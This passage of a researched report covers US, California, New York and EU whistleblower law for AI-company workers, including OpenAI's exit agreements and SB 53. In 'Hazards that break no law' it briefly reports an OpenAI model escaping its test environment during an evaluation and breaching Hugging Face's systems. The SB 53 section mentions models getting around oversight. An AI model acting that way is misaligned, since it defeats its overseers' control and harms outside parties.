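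- The founding documents of the company that held the equity allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and to decide who could sell.

By excluding the man from share sales, OpenAI could have left him with shares he could not turn into money, while truthfully saying that it never took back vested equity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on May 18. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the language dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the demand, and Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023. Their signatures don't prove that they read every clause, but they make ignorance a poor excuse. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher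 who had moved to Anthropic, later alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the person who left, so senior people who negotiated their departures may have remained bound. The confidentiality agreements stayed in force. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had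 historically been able to sell shares at the same price as others, and that it did not expect this to change.

Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, while the law had offered him little protection.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

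On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

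1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had conceded most of this twelve days earlier.
2. It would set up a process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, with anonymity that employees could verify for themselves. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline that the company runs requires employees to trust the company.
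3. It would let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It would not retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees would have to use it first. Until then, they would be free to go to the public.

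The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, because it would let employees override a confidentiality agreement if they judged that the other channels had failed. In its response to the letter, OpenAI welcomed "rigorous debate" and pointed to its hotline, but did not adopt the principles.

The accusations accompanying the letter were fairly vague. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint concerned a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, which he said had gone ahead without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but readers cannot tell whether a former employee is withholding evidence or has none.

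### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a formal complaint they had recently filed. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the lawyers wanted the agency to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted its staff. According to the letter, the agreements made no exception for reports of securities violations, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees waive rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked for a penalty even if OpenAI was already reforming the agreements, so that other AI companies would take notice. OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower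 policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained the letter and asked OpenAI for records. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether the company had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He set a deadline of August 15.

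No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The agency often closes investigations without a public announcement, so this doesn't mean it cleared the company.

### Other companies and the 2026 dismissals

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024 and said that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose the clauses. He said that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 the company revised its safety policy to say that these clauses would not prevent staff from raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clauses themselves. Much less is public about exit terms at other large developers, perhaps because some of the people who know the terms have agreed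 to keep them confidential.

A company that gives up nondisparagement clauses can still fire people for breaking its confidentiality rules. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company told the Wall Street Journal they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that Bloomberg reported some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes.

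Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who withheld judgment on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared. He pointed out that California law protects disclosures to the government and inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. If the allegation is accurate, the researchers probably chose a recipient that no current whistleblower law covers, however serious the information was.

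### Federal limits on silencing clauses

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company breaks the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. It can also break the rule without banning reports. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements allowed former staff to take part in SEC investigations but not to receive money for it. Foot Locker paid $148,000 in the settlement, which covered 148 agreements.

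That was low by recent standards. In September 2024 seven companies settled similar charges for just over $3 million in total, an average of about $430,000 each. Earlier that year J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements with its clients. Even so, a typical penalty is tiny compared with the $50 million that concealment saved the company in the earlier example.

The rule covers private companies, but it protects only reports to the SEC about securities law. If an engineer believes her employer told investors that a model passed a safety test it had failed, she can take the results to the SEC. If the company told investors nothing misleading, the rule probably doesn't help her, however dangerous the model is.

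The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects disclosures to a broader list of recipients. It gives a person immunity from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's contract, the employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

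The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that involve no violation of law. It protects only against trade-secret claims, so a company may still argue that an employee broke her contract, although courts have been reluctant to enforce contracts that would stop people from reporting crimes to the authorities. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to obtain the evidence.

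The National Labor Relations Board protects employees' right to act together over their pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered severance to eleven workers on condition that they kept the terms confidential and did not disparage the hospital. The Board held that offering such broad terms is unlawful even if nobody signs. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but did not decide whether the Board had been right to change its earlier, more lenient rule. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The withdrawal left the ruling in place, but the Board often reverses itself when its majority changes, so the ruling is the least dependable of the federal limits.

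In any case, the statute offers only modest protection to workers at AI companies. It excludes supervisors and managers, who may know the most about a hazard. It would probably cover a complaint about excessive workloads on a safety team, since that concerns working conditions, but it might not cover a warning that a model could help someone attack a power grid. Employers can also protect genuine trade secrets.

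### California's limits

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, voids terms in an exit agreement that stop a person from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the person has reason to believe is unlawful. Unlike the federal rules, it protects what a former employee tells the press or anyone else. It also requires the company to tell the person about the right to consult a lawyer and to allow at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met the five-day minimum.

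The Act still allows agreements to keep trade secrets confidential, along with other information that doesn't involve unlawful acts in the workplace. It therefore offers weak protection to someone who exposes a lawful but dangerous model.

Under SB 53, as given in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not make, adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. A separate provision bans contracts that stop covered employees from making reports that California's general whistleblower statute protects.

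The ban therefore overrides a confidentiality agreement that would keep a covered safety researcher from giving test results to the attorney general, but not one that keeps her from giving them to a newspaper or an outside safety group. SB 53 also allows a nondisparagement clause that makes an exception for the protected reports, so even a clause forbidding public criticism for life could comply.

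### Whether SB 53 helps people who have left

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its contract ban does not mention former employees, so its effect on them may depend on when they signed and what the company did afterward.

Suppose that, on her last day, a covered researcher signs an exit agreement that would stop her from reporting to the attorney general. Because she is still an employee, the company violates SB 53 by entering into the agreement. If the company sues her under it a year later, she has a good argument that it is enforcing a contract SB 53 forbids. The same argument should work for an agreement she signed before the law took effect in January 2026, because the ban covers enforcement as well as signing.

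Her position is weaker if she signs two weeks after leaving, as OpenAI's 60-day window would have allowed. The company could argue that the contract did not restrict a covered employee because she no longer had a job when she signed. It could make a similar argument if she made her first report after leaving and the company then excluded her from a tender offer.

A former employee could reply that SB 53's ban would be nearly useless if a company could avoid it by sending her the agreement the day after she left. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), the US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument and held that the word "employees" in federal discrimination law's ban on retaliation included former employees. A California court doesn't have to follow that reading but might well find it persuasive. Until one does, a former employee takes a real risk by relying on SB 53.

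Kokotajlo would probably have gained little from it even while he was employed. His job was to forecast AI progress, which may not count as managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and he wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would expressly cover former employees and contractors. It would forbid discrimination against whistleblowers in the terms of "post-employment", which probably include the right to sell shares. No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights it creates. A researcher who signed an exit agreement promising never to contact a regulator or member of Congress about an AI danger would still be protected if she did so.

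The bill leaves in place restrictions on speaking to the press or the public. Its non-waiver clause is also weaker than SB 53's ban in one respect, because it makes an improper waiver ineffective but does not expressly prohibit a company from asking for one.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep information confidential. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training method that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes, and it would invest less if any employee could give that method away. Security is a stronger reason at an AI company than at most businesses. Details of how a developer stores its models could help a foreign government steal them, and an unpublished test may contain working instructions for an attack.

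Confidentiality also protects candid debate inside the company. Safety staff need to be able to write that a release looks dangerous, and sometimes be wrong, without expecting the press to publish the memo. If every frank note might become public, managers would have another reason to discourage written analysis.

The usual reply is that a narrow exception for safety reports preserves most of these benefits. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which another organisation could use to replicate a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An employee can often report that managers released a model after it failed a test, without explaining how the model was built. If those details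 matter, she can give them to an official who has a duty to keep them secret.

This works well for trade secrets if the recipient can protect them, but less well for security, because some of the most dangerous information has no commercial value. A method for defeating a model's safeguards may fall outside Saunders's definition of a trade secret, yet publishing it could do great harm. That risk supports limiting the exception to recipients with secure systems, and it is the best argument against letting each employee decide when to go public.

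Candour is the hardest to preserve, since the frank memo is often what a regulator needs to see. But employees have been able to take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC for years, and companies still write things down. A safety exception would probably make some managers more guarded, though their comfort would not justify keeping every memo secret if one described a danger to the public.

### Void clauses that still deter

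An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, because few of them know it is unenforceable. OpenAI's exit terms may have been partly void from the start, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and the company was offering departing employees equity they already owned. But someone with seven days to decide and most of her savings at stake is unlikely to challenge the terms in court.

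Suppose the company threatens to cancel $1.7 million of her equity, and her lawyer is 90% sure that the company would lose in court. Her expected loss is still $170,000. If fighting the case would also cost her $150,000 in unrecoverable legal fees, speaking out costs her $320,000 on average. That is more than the $300,000 that the engineer in the earlier example would sacrifice for her conscience, so the clause keeps her silent even though a court would very probably strike it down.

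There is evidence from noncompete agreements, which forbid workers to join a rival, that a contract can deter people even when it is unenforceable. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020) that American workers who had signed a noncompete were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts would not enforce it. Workers' beliefs about whether their employer would sue helped explain their behavior. Speaking out about a hazard is a different decision from changing jobs, but it involves much the same fear of being sued.

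The company risks little by including the clause. If nobody challenges it, it works, and if someone does, a court will usually only refuse to enforce it. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, as one would expect if most people obeyed the threat. A rule that only voids such clauses leaves companies with the same incentive to write them. A penalty for writing them is therefore important, but $1,000 per agreement may be too small to have much effect.

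SB 53 requires frontier developers to inform covered employees of their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. This should make void clauses less likely to deter current staff, but people who left before the law took effect may never see a notice.

Owning shares in a company can discourage criticism of it even without a nondisparagement clause. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit he was supporting succeeded. A former employee who exposes a serious hazard may also reduce the value of her shares, and no rule about contracts can prevent that.

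## What general whistleblower law covers and where it stops

Even if a court strikes down a secrecy clause, the company can still fire the person who signed it. An AI worker who reports a hazard therefore also needs a statute that forbids her employer to punish her. Apart from California's SB 53, the U.S. statutes she could use were written for other industries.

In a hypothetical case, tests at an AI developer show that its new model can take control of a chemical plant's safety systems. The company has no fix, says nothing publicly and releases the model on schedule, which no statute forbids. If an engineer who ran the tests tells someone, most general whistleblower laws protect her only if she can point to something more, such as a lie to investors or a false statement to a government customer.

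### California and New York

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. It forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting a problem to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. It also forbids retaliation based on the employer's belief that she has reported or may report, even if she hasn't yet. In 2023 California's supreme court held, in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's*, that a report is protected even if the recipient already knew about the problem. That helps members of a safety team, whose managers have often seen the same test results.

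However, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The chemical-plant result alone does not meet this condition. If the company had told its customers that testing found no dangerous abilities, the engineer could reasonably believe that it had broken consumer-protection law, and the section would protect a report to the state attorney general.

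The section protects employees, not independent contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that frontier developers often use contractors to evaluate and red-team models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses). Some of these workers may still be protected, despite what their contracts suggest. The section treats certain companies that use agency workers as those workers' employer. LawAI also thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is really an employee. A self-employed expert who tests models for several developers has a much weaker argument.

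The section also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a developer could say that it fired the engineer for revealing a secret testing method, not for reporting a violation. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials would protect her from a trade-secret lawsuit, but it does not clearly protect her job.

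New York's law is broader. Section 740 of its Labor Law (*Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. An engineer in New York could therefore take the chemical-plant result to a regulator, a prosecutor or a member of Congress without naming any law the company had broken.

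Until 2022, section 740 generally required a real violation of law that also created a danger, and an employee who was mistaken about the law lost her case. An amendment passed in 2021 made either a violation or a danger sufficient. The employee now needs only a reasonable belief, as a New York trial court confirmed in *Azhar v BlackRock Inc* (2026).

Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The law waives this duty in five situations:

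- there is an imminent and serious danger to the public;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the practice could endanger a child's welfare;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The engineer in the example could rely on the last of these, because her managers saw the results and released the model anyway. The exception for imminent danger is riskier. Its wording requires that the danger exist and does not mention the employee's belief, so an employee who goes straight to a regulator and turns out to be wrong about the danger might lose her protection.

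Section 740 does not protect a report to a newspaper. It also generally covers only people who work in New York, while many of the largest developers are headquartered in California. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most other states protect only reports of legal violations, though this simplifies the law slightly. New Jersey, for example, also protects employees who object to practices that conflict with a clear public policy on health or safety. An AI worker's right to warn the government of a lawful danger still depends heavily on the state where she works.

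### Fraud on investors

Congress has usually passed whistleblower laws for one industry at a time, often after a scandal. The Labor Department enforces more than twenty of them, which protect workers such as airline mechanics and nuclear plant staff, but none was written for AI. The laws most likely to help an AI worker in the private sector concern fraud.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Its whistleblower protections apply to companies that have registered a class of securities, such as shares, with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it. They also apply to subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's consolidated accounts. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or another federal offence involving fraud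 against shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

If the engineer works for such a company and it claims in its annual report that the model passed a safety test it failed, the Act protects her when she reports the false claim to her manager. Without such a misstatement, the Act does not cover a warning about the chemical plant. Lies to customers may amount to wire fraud, but courts have disagreed about whether the Act covers fraud that has nothing to do with shareholders.

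The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second ban on retaliation, along with rewards for some reports to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers alleged that a property company had fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected his Dodd-Frank claim. The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, and the Court held that an employee who reports only inside the company doesn't fit the definition.

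Dodd-Frank still matters to AI workers because, like the SEC's rule against silencing clauses, it covers private companies. In 2018, for example, the SEC accused Theranos of securities fraud, although the company had never listed on a stock market. An engineer at a private developer who writes to the SEC that her company lied to its investors about a safety test therefore has federal protection. If she takes the same evidence only to the head of safety, which is where many conscientious employees start, Dodd-Frank does not protect her, and neither does Sarbanes-Oxley unless it covers her company.

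### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Sarbanes-Oxley's protection begins when the registration takes effect, not at filing, because the company then has to file reports with the SEC. From that day, an Anthropic employee can report suspected fraud to a manager or Congress, not only to the SEC, and have a federal claim if the company retaliates.

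Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are publicly traded, so the Act already covers their AI staff in the United States. Researchers in London at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, are less likely to be protected, because courts have generally refused to apply the Act to people who work abroad. As with Anthropic, protection at OpenAI and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, starts when a registration takes effect. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors, which could include staff at a firm that Microsoft hires to test a model.

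A company that offers shares to the public also has to make more statements that a hazard could make false. It must publish a prospectus describing the main risks of the investment, and then update investors every quarter. Suppose the developer's prospectus warns that its models "could" one day help someone attack industrial equipment, when its own tests have already shown that one can. A reader would think the danger was hypothetical. The engineer could reasonably believe that the company is misleading investors, and she could then report the chemical-plant result as securities fraud.

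Alphabet faced a similar claim over a flaw in its social network, Google+, which had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users. Alphabet discovered the flaw in 2018 but did not disclose it, and told investors in its next quarterly report that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, holding that a warning that something might happen can be misleading if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

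Securities law doesn't cover every hazard at a public company, partly because silence is not always fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions. The rules for a prospectus also forbid leaving out facts that the law requires a company to include. But an employee has little to contradict if the company's later reports say little about safety, and nothing to contradict if they describe the hazard accurately.

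Second, the hazard must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors are concerned with the loss to the company, which can be far smaller than the loss to everyone else. For a developer worth $500 billion, the $50 million expected liability in the earlier example is 0.01 per cent of its value. An employee could still argue that the hazard threatened the company's reputation or might bring new regulation, but she would have to base her case on the share price even though her real concern was the people near the chemical plant.

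### Developers that sell to the government

The False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against the federal government and protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop it, including through internal complaints. The company does not have to be publicly traded. If an AI developer sells its model to the Army and falsely certifies that it ran security tests, the Act protects an engineer who objects. There is no false claim to report if the developer sells the model only to private customers, or if it tells the Army the truth and the Army buys the model anyway.

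Two further statutes protect employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. *Senate Mulls Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors* explains that one covers the Defense Department and NASA and the other covers civilian agencies. Most of the disclosures they protect concern the government's money, such as gross waste of federal funds or a violation of law related to a contract. But both also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and neither explicitly requires the danger to come from the contracted work.

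These statutes may be the most useful existing federal protection for AI workers, and discussions of AI whistleblowing often overlook them. In 2025 the Defense Department announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the engineer works for a developer with a federal contract, she has a good argument that the statutes protect her in taking the chemical-plant result to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. She would not have this protection at a developer without federal money, or if she went to a newspaper.

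The argument might not succeed, because a court could decide that the danger must have some connection with the contract. It is also unclear whether the whistleblower statute treats OpenAI's award as a contract. The Defense Department made the award through an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal that avoids many of the usual procurement rules.

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would strengthen these statutes. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, without objection on May 21, 2026, and the House passed a similar bill, H.R. 5578, on July 20. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026), both bills would cover former employees, protect people who refuse unlawful orders and stop federal officials from ordering a contractor to retaliate. No private agreement could waive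 these rights, and employers could not force such disputes into arbitration. Accounts differ on whether the House bill covers the staff of intelligence contractors, which could affect AI companies working with spy agencies. The Center says both bills would protect them, while FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* says the House bill leaves them out.

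On November 30 the House took up an amended version of S. 4631 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, as Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) had announced. The bill appeared to pass on a voice vote, but its floor manager, Representative Glenn Grothman, objected that too few members were present. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported that the House then postponed the vote. If the House passes the amended bill, the Senate must still accept the changes before it can go to the president.

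Under an executive order of November 20, agencies should consider ending the contracts of companies that fail to notify the White House about requests from Congress or to follow its instructions on what to withhold, according to Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The order cannot repeal an employee's statutory right to approach a member of Congress, but it gives a developer that fears losing its contracts a new reason to discourage its staff from using that right.

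### Government employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who report violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuses of authority, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Unlike the private-sector laws, the Act can also protect disclosures to the press, if the information is not classified and no statute specifically prohibits its release.

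The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean was an air marshal whose agency warned of a possible hijacking plot and, shortly afterward, planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save on hotels. He told a reporter about the plan, Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision. It later fired him for disclosing sensitive information. The Court ruled for MacLean because only the agency's own regulations, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure.

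Suppose a government scientist repeats the engineer's tests and gets the same chemical-plant result, but her agency ignores it. The Act protects her if she reports the danger to Congress, and perhaps if she tells a reporter. It does not protect the company's engineer, who found the hazard first and probably knows more about it.

The government scientist may also find her rights hard to use. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that in September 2026 the Trump administration was considering a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements for federal employees. The bill in the title, from Virginia Democrats, would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking such an agreement. The law already requires these agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights, but a nervous employee may not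 trust that statement.

### The European Union's Whistleblower Directive

The European Union adopted a general Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and its member countries apply it through their own laws. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. A whistleblower may disclose a trade secret if she follows the Directive's rules and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, so an employer can't rely on an exception like the one in California's section 1102.5.

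The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and consumer protection. The AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. Before then, the Directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the breach also fell within one of the fields already listed.

Like California's law, the Directive protects people who report a breach, not merely a danger, but the AI Act makes many dangers into breaches. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. If the developer in the example sells its model in Europe and did nothing about the chemical-plant result, the engineer could reasonably believe it had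 broken the duty to reduce systemic risks. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. It would probably not protect a report about a smaller model that falls outside these duties and breaks no other rule.

The engineer can report to the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. In November 2025 the Office opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The Directive protects people who report to an EU body in the same way as those who report to a national authority. She does not have to report inside the company first, and she is still protected from retaliation if someone later identifies her.

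Going public is subject to stricter conditions. The Directive protects a public disclosure if the person has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
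- reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

A released model that can disable safety systems at a chemical plant might well meet the first condition. None of the American statutes described above gives private-sector AI workers a comparable route to the press.

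European law offers limited help to someone working in San Francisco. She can use the AI Office's tool from there, and her report may prompt an investigation, but a California court would be unlikely to apply the Directive if her employer fired her. Anonymity would probably protect her better than the Directive.

### Hazards that break no law

In the United States, the engineer can usually report the chemical-plant result safely only if she works in New York, works for the government or perhaps a federal contractor, or works for a company that has also lied to someone. These conditions have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

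The argument for covering lawful dangers is that legislators cannot ban a hazard they don't know about. Employees working on a new technology often discover a danger before any rule addresses it, which is when a law that protects only reports of violations is weakest. Such a law can also leave employees unprotected until the harm has occurred. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told the government. An employee who reported the break-in afterward could at least argue that someone had violated computer-crime law, but one who warned early enough to prevent it would have had only a prediction to report.

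Critics object that "danger" is too vague a standard for legal protection. An employer can look up whether a practice is illegal, but reasonable people disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and almost any release at an AI company worries someone on the staff. If every such worry could support a lawsuit, managers might hesitate to overrule a cautious colleague or dismiss a poor performer, and courts would have to judge technical questions on which experts disagree.

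These drawbacks are real, but courts have had decades to work out what "substantial and specific danger" means. Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, brought one such case after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 the court held that her warning about reduced patrols on a busy parkway disclosed such a danger, and she did not have to show that a catastrophe was coming.

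Courts have also rejected weak claims. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services*, a New York court held that a company's alleged failure to check whether job applicants could legally work in the country did not endanger public health or safety. Federal courts have refused to protect warnings about remote or vague dangers. British law is further evidence that a broad test is workable. Since 1999 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law, provided the report is in the public interest and goes to a suitable recipient.

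These precedents suggest that the chemical-plant result has a good chance of qualifying, because it describes a particular ability, an identifiable target and a model that the public can already use. A memo arguing that the company's research might lead to an uncontrollable system within ten years probably does not qualify, even if its author is right. The vagueness objection therefore seems overstated as a reason to reject the standard. A better criticism is that the standard may exclude some of the risks that worry AI researchers most, because those risks are uncertain, distant and hard to describe in detail.

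Vagueness can also hurt the employee. If doubts about the meaning of "danger" cut the protected engineer's chance of recovering her losses in court from 50% to 30%, her expected loss would rise from $250,000 to $350,000. That is more than she would sacrifice for her conscience, so she would stay silent. A clearer definition could therefore help both sides. A legislature can list the hazards that count and set a minimum number of casualties, as California did in SB 53, so that the company knows better which warnings are protected. But an engineer who foresees an accident that would kill 40 people and injure nobody else may then find that her warning falls below the minimum.

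## California's SB 53: who is protected and for reporting what

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It makes some kinds of concealment illegal, so employees of AI companies can report them as violations of law. It also protects a smaller group of employees who report certain extreme dangers, even if the company has broken no law.

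### Disclosure duties and penalties

The Act places some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large ones, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duties listed below come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
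| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in that report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers |
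| Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers |

The company writes its own framework. The Act lists ten topics the framework must address, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, but sets no minimum standard of safety. A cautious company might therefore promise very little, though whatever it promises becomes binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this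 and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

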